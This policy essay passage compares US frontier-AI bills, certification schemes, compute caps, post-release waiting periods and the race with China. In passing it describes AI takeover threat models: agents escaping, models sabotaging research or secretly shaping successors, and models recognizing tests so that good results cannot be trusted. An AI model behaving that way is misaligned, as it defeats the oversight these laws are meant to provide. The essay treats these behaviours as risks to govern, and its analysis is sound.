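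The government would have some indirect leverage. If the weakness also breached the developer's own safety framework, the attorney general could seek a fine and a court order. The under secretary could write stricter minimum requirements for those frameworks. The bill also mentions rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make some remedies compulsory. But this phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, and the bill attaches no specific penalty for a developer that ignores them. Publicity may have more effect, since anyone the model later harmed could use a published warning as strong evidence.

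### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order exempted them.

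This power may be wider than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. On a literal reading, a model with a material chance of escaping next year presents a risk today, so the secretary could suspend it. A court might accept this reading or might limit emergency orders to actual emergencies. Either way, the secretary has to show that the model is dangerous, so the developer can continue if the evidence is inconclusive.

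A developer that defies an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. That would be $3.65 billion over a year, or about 5.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August. The ordinary fine of $1 million a day would be about 0.6%. People who willfully break an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry executives more than either fine.

### What the states could no longer do

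The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. The clause would also stop states from requiring developers to obtain certification before training or releasing a model, if the requirement's purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Act does not create a federal certification requirement.

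An earlier draft of the broader bill would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties.

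The argument for collective restraint favors a single national law, because it gives every developer in the country the same limits. But preempting state laws also means that if a future secretary of commerce decided not to use the emergency power, California could not pass its own certification law. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states set stricter rules.

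### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal focuses mainly on testing models, whereas the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would mainly assess companies. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block a release if it judged the risks unacceptable, without having to find that a catastrophe was imminent. The plan's revenue-based fines would suit companies of very different sizes better than a fixed daily fine.

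The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could halt training or internal use, whereas the power Anthropic proposed in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, applied to releases.

Congress could combine the two by letting the secretary of commerce act whenever an IVO found safeguards inadequate, whether or not the danger was imminent. This small change to the text would have a large effect in practice. The developer could still proceed until somebody made a finding against it.

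### Voluntary reviews and sudden restrictions

The executive branch has so far chosen voluntary review. Trump signed an order setting up reviews of new frontier models days before the Great American AI Act came out, ArcaMax reported in June. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can decline a review without breaking the law.

The administration nevertheless restricted particular models. In June it temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Five Democratic senators then asked what standards it was applying. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, calls the administration's responses to the two companies' models haphazard. In August the White House drew up a framework for the voluntary reviews but did not publish it.

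Keeping a framework unpublished may be useful for some tests, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them. But the public cannot tell what result would make the government object, or whether the government treats every company alike. This makes the framework a weak basis for a common limit, because a company will not slow down on the assumption that its rivals face the same standard if nobody outside the government and the companies knows what the standard is.

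Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure. A developer could ask a court to set aside any other restriction imposed for that reason. The administration could still act on other grounds, such as export controls.

### Where the bills stand

No federal bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI has become law. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on H.R. 9925 since its introduction and referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July.

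The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a mandatory-review bill, failed in the Senate on September 29. Senator Mark Warner asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is little evidence of how many senators support it.

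Warner has also introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), which *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) describes as mandatory government testing before deployment. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking abilities, and three weeks is a meaningful delay. But the delay applies only to release, and the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. One agency would also hold the weights of every leading American model, which would make it a valuable target for spies.

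Senate negotiators had been working on a broader draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

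Other proposals range from disclosure to prohibition:

- One group of senators wants the FTC to enforce disclosure duties, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have pressed for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported. In 2025 the two had proposed making participation in an Energy Department testing program a condition of deployment.
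- John Kennedy announced a bill to require an AI "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it.
- Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
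- The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make suing AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Any of these bills that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and to become law they also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

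### What a certification law would need

Congress could build a certification law from parts of the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill's registration clause, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, which lists only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. A certification law would need much the same clause, but it would require a certificate for the developer's safety case instead of a disclosure statement.

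| Element | FRONTIER Act | Certification law |
|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | Training, internal use and release, mainly through reports | Separate permission for large training runs, internal use and release |
| Acceptance criterion | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A limit on risk at each stage, and tests that the safeguards must pass |
| Certifiers | Licensed by the government and chosen by the developer | Licensed and assigned by the government |
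| Default when nobody has decided | The developer may proceed | The developer must wait |
| Deadlines and appeals | For answering reports and challenging emergency orders | For the certifier's decision, with appeal to the regulator and then a court |
| Penalties | Fixed daily fines, and prison for willfully defying an emergency order | Fines based on revenue, orders to stop, and prison for willful evasion |
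| Funding | Developers pay their own IVOs; fees cover only the cost of registration | A levy on developers pays for the certifiers and the regulator |
| Transition | Assessments could begin more than two years after the bill becomes law | Temporary permits until certifiers are ready |

A certification law would need to define carefully which activities it covers. Developers run thousands of small experiments, and requiring a certificate for each would stop ordinary research. The law might require one only for training runs above a set cost and for changes to a model that more than minimally increase the danger, as in nuclear power. The regulator should be able to raise or lower the threshold.

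Congress would also have to decide who sets the acceptance criterion. It could write a general principle into the statute, such as a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and let the regulator set numbers and tests. A number in the statute could be out of date within a year. If the statute included no principle or number, each certifier might apply its own idea of safety, and companies with lenient certifiers would develop AI faster.

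A deadline for the certifier matters because the developer cannot proceed without an answer. If the certifier missed the deadline, a court could order it to decide. The court could also send back an unreasonable refusal for reconsideration, but it could not issue the certificate itself, because judges are no better than legislators at evaluating safety cases.

American courts may also object if a private certifier makes the final decision. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private body regulate horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the body's rules. Congress then gave the commission more control, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether that was enough. A certification law would be more likely to survive a challenge if the certifier made a recommendation and a federal official confirmed or rejected it, with written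 reasons.

The FRONTIER Act's timetable is too slow for certification. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the under secretary would have until late August to write the rules. If the first IVO got its license three months later, the very large developers would have until November 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until May 2029. By then, if METR's trend continued, the length of task that AI agents can handle would have grown more than 150-fold since the bill became law. The emergency power would apply sooner, but for two years the secretary would have no IVO to warn of the danger.

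A certification law with that timetable would either start too late or ban frontier development until certifiers existed. Temporary permits could avoid both problems. For example, developers might keep using existing models under conditions the government could check quickly, such as monitoring every internal agent and cutting training off from the internet. Full certificates would be required first for new training runs above the threshold, perhaps six months after the law passed, and later for internal use of older models. The government would have to do the earliest reviews itself, which it could not do with CAISI's current budget.

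### One model under two laws

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, spends enough on AI to be in the top tier, and already has an IVO at work. It wants to start training a new model on January 1, begin using it as a research agent on April 1, and release it on July 1. Its monitoring system does not cover some of its reinforcement learning runs, a gap like the one that outside testers found at OpenAI. No agent has escaped, and experts disagree about whether one would try.

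Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer starts training on January 1 without asking for permission. In April its engineers begin using the model, and the developer includes the risks in its quarterly report to the government. On May 1 the IVO delivers its regular assessment. The IVO has found the monitoring gap and judges the safeguards inadequate, but does not think a catastrophe is imminent. By May 15 the developer replies that it will close the gap in September. By May 22 the IVO answers that this is too late. By May 31 the under secretary has the IVO's opinion, and the public can read a redacted version of its assessment.

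The agents keep working throughout. On July 1 the developer publishes the required report and releases the model. If it has followed its own framework and met every deadline, it owes no fine. If an agent escaped in August, the developer would have 72 hours to report it, and the secretary could then suspend the model.

Under a certification law, the developer applies on December 1 for permission to train. The certifier has 30 days to decide and refuses on December 31 because of the unmonitored runs. The developer spends three weeks extending its monitoring, and the certifier takes another week to check the work. Training starts on January 29, four weeks late.

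Three months later, the model is ready for internal use. The certifier has been collecting evidence during training, so it needs only 30 more days. It finds that the model often recognizes tests, which makes the good results hard to trust. It therefore approves a narrower use than the developer requested: for three months, 200 engineers may use the model on a network without internet access. If the evidence from this stage is good and the review for release takes place in the meantime, the developer releases the model to the public at the end of August, about two months late. If the evidence is bad, the model remains limited to internal use.

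On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI agents can complete grows by nearly half in two months. That is a considerable loss if the unmonitored runs were harmless, which neither the developer nor the certifier may ever learn. The certifier could also miss the gap, and the developer would then proceed with an official certificate and probably too much confidence. Publishing a redacted version of each certificate's reasons, as the FRONTIER Act requires for IVO reports, would give outsiders a chance to catch such a mistake.

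The two laws would differ less if the evidence were clear. If an agent had already broken out and attacked another company, an emergency order could stop the model under the FRONTIER Act too. Certification changes the result when the developer cannot show that the model is safe and the government cannot show that it is dangerous, as is usual with a new frontier model. The developer's American rivals would also have to wait for certificates, but a competitor abroad would not.

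## How much time one country's limits could buy

An American certification law cannot make a Chinese company wait. Many opponents of restraint consider this a decisive objection, and some people who want a slowdown also worry about it. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### The China objection

The strongest form of the objection grants that advanced AI is dangerous. The United States is ahead by months, so a delay longer than that could put Chinese companies in front. Once AI does most AI research, a small lead could grow into lasting military and economic dominance. The world would still face the dangerous system somewhat later, from developers American certifiers could not inspect. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He writes that without restraint between countries, restraint at home "will only go so far", and he worries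 about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much safety the delay buys and how likely it is to cost the lead. In Carlsmith's illustrative race between two countries, the chance of catastrophe is 50% if your own country wins and 60% if the rival does. Suppose the United States would certainly win at full speed, and a law would cut the risk from American AI to 40%. The law also creates a probability *q* that China wins instead. If a future led by the rival is worth 0.8 and one led by your own country is worth 1, the law is worth

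(1 − *q*) × 0.6 + *q* × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.6 − 0.28*q*

Without the law, the risk is 50%, so the law is worth having if *q* is below about 36%. If the delay cut the risk only to 48%, *q* would have to be below 10%. The law can be worth a considerable risk of losing the lead only if companies use the delay to improve safety greatly, rather than spend it on paperwork.

### Four ways to slow development

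In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for slowing American developers. Three limit progress directly, so no one has to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

The simplest limit, which the group treats as a stopgap, is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models the public never sees. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power only for outside customers and leave any surplus idle. Auditors would check that nobody was training anything, which is easier than judging what the training is for. A company could prepare by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, so progress might jump when training resumed. A strict pause would also stop any safety experiment that needs a lot of computing power, although the point of slowing down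 is to make time for such work.

Requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses would let some training continue. Companies might have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Researchers could then run fewer experiments and only smaller training runs. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities a little, as much as another 5% of computing power would.

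A company could get around the customer share by having another firm produce training data with its models and then buying the data. It could also train on its records of customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and rely on protected whistleblowers and auditors with employee-like access to catch violations.

The safety share is harder to police because much research improves both safety and capability. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then pay the full cost of research its rivals could use for free. But companies would not want to publish the code behind their best models, so their safety researchers might have to study less relevant ones. Chinese developers could also read the results. To limit these problems, the group would start with a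 share of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

The third option is a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research. On METR's trend, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest one can, so the rule would slow research. It would also delay when a highly capable model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop them if companies used them to hide prohibited research.

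The last option, the monthly cap on assessed risk, slows a company only when outside assessors think its plans are too dangerous. A company could evade the cap by persuading the assessors to lower their estimates.

### Checking how companies use their chips

Auditors can enforce the shares only if they know how a company uses its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who ran it, on what data and for how long. A company would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of randomly chosen projects. An independent auditor would check the figures.

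On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company limited to spending 15% on capability research could spend 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. With a 5% limit, the same error would let it spend 11%, more than double the limit. A very strict limit therefore needs much better auditing than a moderate one.

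Someone also has to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would resolve doubtful cases against the company, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up AI. This is sensible, but it would sometimes penalize real safety work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, AI policy commentator Anton Leicht (2026) accepts that limits on computing power are easy to measure but says they look fairly easy to game.

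Enforcing the nine-month rule requires the same records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. For example, an auditor who reads every conversation with the newest model would not see what a copy does in an undisclosed data center.

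Even companies that obeyed the limits could keep improving their algorithms with little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining two of their models, and estimates the computing power needed to develop each one. Strict caps on computing power would still have allowed about half of them. However, the requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations have been doubling every year, so a cap may block more of the important ones in future.

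A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing power allows more research as the company buys more chips. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research without a limit. A 15% cap would cut this by a factor of about 4.3, but if the company's total computing power doubled every year, it would return to its original amount of research in just over two years. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a cap of 10% of what companies were spending on computing at the end of 2026, or even zero.

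It also matters where the computing power for safety research comes from. The economist Li Gan modeled a developer that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a high-risk case, and from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk one. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's plan, which guarantees customers 70% of the chips. It also partly answers the China objection, because moving chips from customers to safety research does not delay American capabilities. But the model limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, so it cannot show that a long delay would add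 little. It also relies on an assumption about how much each extra hour of computing improves safety, which nobody has measured.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November outline for legislation includes a milder version of the nine-month rule. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but AI companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations. The law therefore needs to draw a line between this routine help and a fully automated cycle.

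Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new, significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The company could presumably sell the model in the meantime, so the public and the authorities might see its abilities before it helped to build anything stronger. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days, but he said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

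On METR's trend, a model 60 to 90 days old can handle tasks roughly 55% to 70% as long as the newest model can, which is a modest handicap for now. If AI began to improve much faster, the same waiting period would leave researchers with far weaker assistants, so the rule automatically slows development more when progress is faster. People who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly can also support the rule, because if they are right, it would hold researchers back only slightly.

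Companies could dispute whether a new model was "significantly" more capable, much as Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system. A developer could also release a series of improvements, each too small to trigger the waiting period, so the agency would need to measure the total improvement since the last model that completed its wait.

### Modeled delays

The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what several of these limits would achieve, taken from Larsen and Dean and from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Full automation of AI research here means that an AI system performs as well as the top human researchers. The "intelligence explosion" is a period when AI improves very rapidly because it does the research itself.

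| Limit | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | The intelligence explosion comes about a year later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
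| 14-day waiting period | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |

A waiting period delays later milestones more than earlier ones because the waits add up. Suppose model A helps build model B, which then helps build model C. If A and B each have to wait 75 days before doing research, C could arrive up to 150 days late. The actual delay would be shorter because people and older models would keep working during the waits.

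Lifland says the waiting-period estimates are medians of wide ranges, and that it is generous to assume the rule covers every small improvement. All the estimates come from one group's model of how AI will speed up AI research, and nobody has been able to test that model on the period that matters. The group also wants AI development to slow down, although it has not exaggerated what the limits can do. Larsen and Dean call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

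elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, conclude that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine them. A cap slows research immediately. A waiting period does little at first but has more effect later, when AI does more of the work.

### Direct limits or safety cases

Compliance with direct limits is easier to measure than the safety of a model. An auditor can be wrong about whether a project counts as capability research, but two auditors with the same records should reach roughly the same total, while two certifiers could read the same safety case and disagree completely about the risk of an AI takeover.

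Direct limits also leave less room for abuse. The AI Futures Project argues that a government could not easily use the same percentage limit for every company to punish one it disliked, whereas nobody could prove that an unfavorable risk assessment was biased. Officials could still enforce the limit selectively, but a company that suspected unfair treatment could at least show a court the number. A common percentage isn't neutral, since a company with three times as many chips could still do three times as much research.

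The AI Futures Project originally thought safety cases were better at gaining time when it is most useful. A constant percentage limit on computing power gains most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is worth more later, when the dangers are greater and better models could help with safety research. A risk limit also rewards companies for choosing safer designs, which a limit on computing power does not.

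By November the group was more doubtful about safety cases. Westover compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A company could also approach a dangerous capability without deploying anything, and a thief could then steal its methods. Westover's main worry is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. With so much pressure to continue, certifiers would probably approve weak cases, and companies would carry on as before with official approval.

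Some of this criticism applies only to a law that blocks deployment. A law requiring permission before large training runs could stop a company earlier, and the certifier could require good security against theft. Westover's worry about weak cases is harder to answer, but direct limits would help because they hold development back even when nobody can judge the risk. They could also start much sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose limits today with very little setup, whereas certification needs an expert staff that hardly exists. A legislature could therefore begin with a cap on research computing and a waiting period, then relax them for developers whose safety cases survive serious review. Leicht likewise recommends using resource limits, safety tests and speed limits in sequence.

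The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes applying limits only once automated AI research passes a threshold that analysts have linked to severe risks. Companies would then get incentives to shift chips and staff from the risky research to other goals, such as new applications. This avoids slowing AI needlessly, but it depends on noticing the threshold in time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree AI has fully automated programming, more dangerous milestones may already have passed. Its members' median forecasts for the full automation of programming range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive limits now, but all support trying out moderate ones.

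### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. On METR's trend, that means the best Chinese models can handle tasks about a fifth to half as long as the best American models can. The estimate is a rough judgment, but others are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, refers to a lead of a few months in research. Open-weight models are commonly thought to trail the best closed ones by three to six months, which is consistent with these estimates because the best open-weight models are Chinese. None of these estimates settles how far behind China is, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released, and Chinese companies may too.

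The AI Futures Project also thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. This is longer than the lead of four to eight months because Chinese companies currently keep pace partly by learning from American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less to copy and have to do more of the work themselves.

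Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A Chinese lab working alone would then need 1.9 months to match each month of American progress, so it would close a gap of four to eight months in about eight to fifteen months. This rough calculation supports the figure of a year.

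On the same figures, an American lab could cut its research computing to about 29% of its current level and still do research as fast as its Chinese rival. The 15% cap would cut Larsen and Dean's example company to about 23%, so China would gain ground slowly. This margin is the best reply to the China objection, because the United States could slow down a lot without immediately losing its lead. But it assumes that Chinese labs don't pool their chips. If three of them did, the American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times.

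Parrack adds that rushing recklessly also causes delays. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. The time saved probably wouldn't make up for a whole year of strict limits, but it could offset a short waiting period.

### Copying, theft and chips

Distillation and published research help Chinese companies follow the frontier, but these methods only let them copy what already exists, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of domestic restraint, since an American law would slow China somewhat even without its consent. Chinese companies could still use the time to catch up completely, and would then have as good a chance as anyone of making the next advance.

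Theft could erase the lead much faster. A spy who stole a finished model's weights would save a Chinese lab the entire cost of developing it. Parrack warns that American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile government, and Westover cites an October incident in which outside security researchers got inside Anthropic. If spies would steal each new model within weeks, racing ahead gives the United States little lasting advantage. A company that slowed down and used the time to improve its security might end up with a larger lead in the models that matter most. But a law that slowed research without requiring better security would not produce this benefit.

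Chips are a more durable American advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a ninefold difference equals about 22 months of growth. The extra computing power would also let the United States run far more AI workers than China, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

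This advantage depends partly on US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei wants to tighten them while slowing development at home. He and Mowshowitz both support the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Export controls can fail if chips are smuggled or a later government relaxes the rules, and they give China a strong reason to make its own chips. The current advantage could be enough for a one-year slowdown, but probably not for a ten-year one.

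### Whether developers would move abroad

Koonin suggested that companies could escape strict supervision by moving to another country. They would need new data centers there, and delays in building them are expensive. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs an American data center more than doubling its electricity price would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. A developer that had to wait a year for a new site abroad could easily lose more than it gained by escaping the law.

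The same estimate also shows why strict rules could push companies away. A company would be tempted to move if American rules delayed it by a year and another country could offer a finished data center. In Carnegie's comparison, India would rise from fifth place to second, ahead of the United States, if it could build a data center a year faster. The AI Futures Project's limits would reduce this temptation, because the developer could keep using its chips to earn money from customers while the law restricted research.

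Congress could also make it less useful for companies to move abroad. The law could cover American companies wherever they train their models, and foreign companies that sell powerful models to Americans. The government could refuse to license exports of advanced chips to countries without similar limits. To avoid the law, a company would then have to give up both American customers and advanced chips. These measures would not affect a researcher who moved to China with knowledge of American algorithms, or a foreign developer that already had enough chips.

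### Whether allies and China would follow

Close allies are the countries most likely to adopt similar rules. American officials could offer them incentives such as chips and access to the best models. Carlsmith describes Amodei's earlier idea of a coalition of democracies that would use rewards and pressure to bring in other countries. But allies have few frontier developers, so their participation would mainly stop American companies from moving there.

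China's participation would matter much more. The AI Futures Project thinks the Chinese government might adopt similar limits because it also wants AI to be safe. China already makes companies wait for clearance before launching many AI services. On Carlsmith's figures for a two-country race, a government that saw its rival slow down would have good reason to do the same. Assuming that the rival will never cooperate can make a mutual slowdown less likely, because both sides then race.

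There is little evidence so far that China's leaders see the risk this way. If they think the danger is small, American restraint gives them a chance to get ahead. The Basel accord is a limited precedent, because Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, while Chinese AI companies depend less on American customers. But the two governments have begun to cooperate a little. After a state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

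If China continued developing AI, the United States could relax its limits as China got closer. The AI Futures Project recommends this flexibility, and Carlsmith also accepts that safety standards might have to change if unapproved projects are catching up. This would protect the US lead, but a model that was too dangerous to approve in March might become acceptable in September because of a release in Beijing, even though nobody had made it safer. The certifier should then have to state that it had accepted a higher risk, rather than claim that the original standard still applied.

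Leicht thinks that Congress and the White House no longer treat competition with China as a sufficient reason to leave AI alone, and that they may soon restrict it whatever China does. The Senate's failure to pass even mandatory reviews is a reason to be cautious about this forecast.

### The case that only an international agreement is enough

Several advocates of domestic limits see them as only a first step. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic limits could provide about a year if China didn't cooperate, while an international agreement could provide several years and perhaps decades. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He thinks companies need more than a year or two to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI helping with the research. No American lead is long enough for such a long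 slowdown, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

Amodei says that good choices can make the risk very small, and Lifland reads him as implying that domestic measures may be enough. Amodei also wants coordination with China, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how much depends on that coordination. The answer depends on how difficult the safety research turns out to be. A cap on research computing combined with a waiting period might nearly provide enough time if researchers need 18 more months, but no domestic law will if they need ten years.

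A one-year delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith would accept one that cut risk by only a percentage point or less. But his comparison leaves out the chance that China takes the lead, so a delay that uses up much of the lead over China has to reduce risk by more than that.

An agreement with China would be much harder to verify than a domestic law. American officials can choose the auditors and prosecute executives who lie to them, but neither government would readily trust the other's inspectors, and a state can hide data centers or tamper with monitoring equipment. The most promising approach is to monitor the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that few companies have enough computing power for frontier AI, and that inspectors could verify how much they have and how they use it, now or in the near future. The AI Futures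 Project wants governments to develop tamper-resistant monitoring equipment before they need it, and thinks experience with auditors at home would help.

Its members disagree with Amodei most about what to do first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would restart development and proceed as slowly as he could without losing. Westover's version of this fallback includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects to gain time. Carlsmith warns that such attacks could lead to a war between great powers, which might itself endanger humanity's future.
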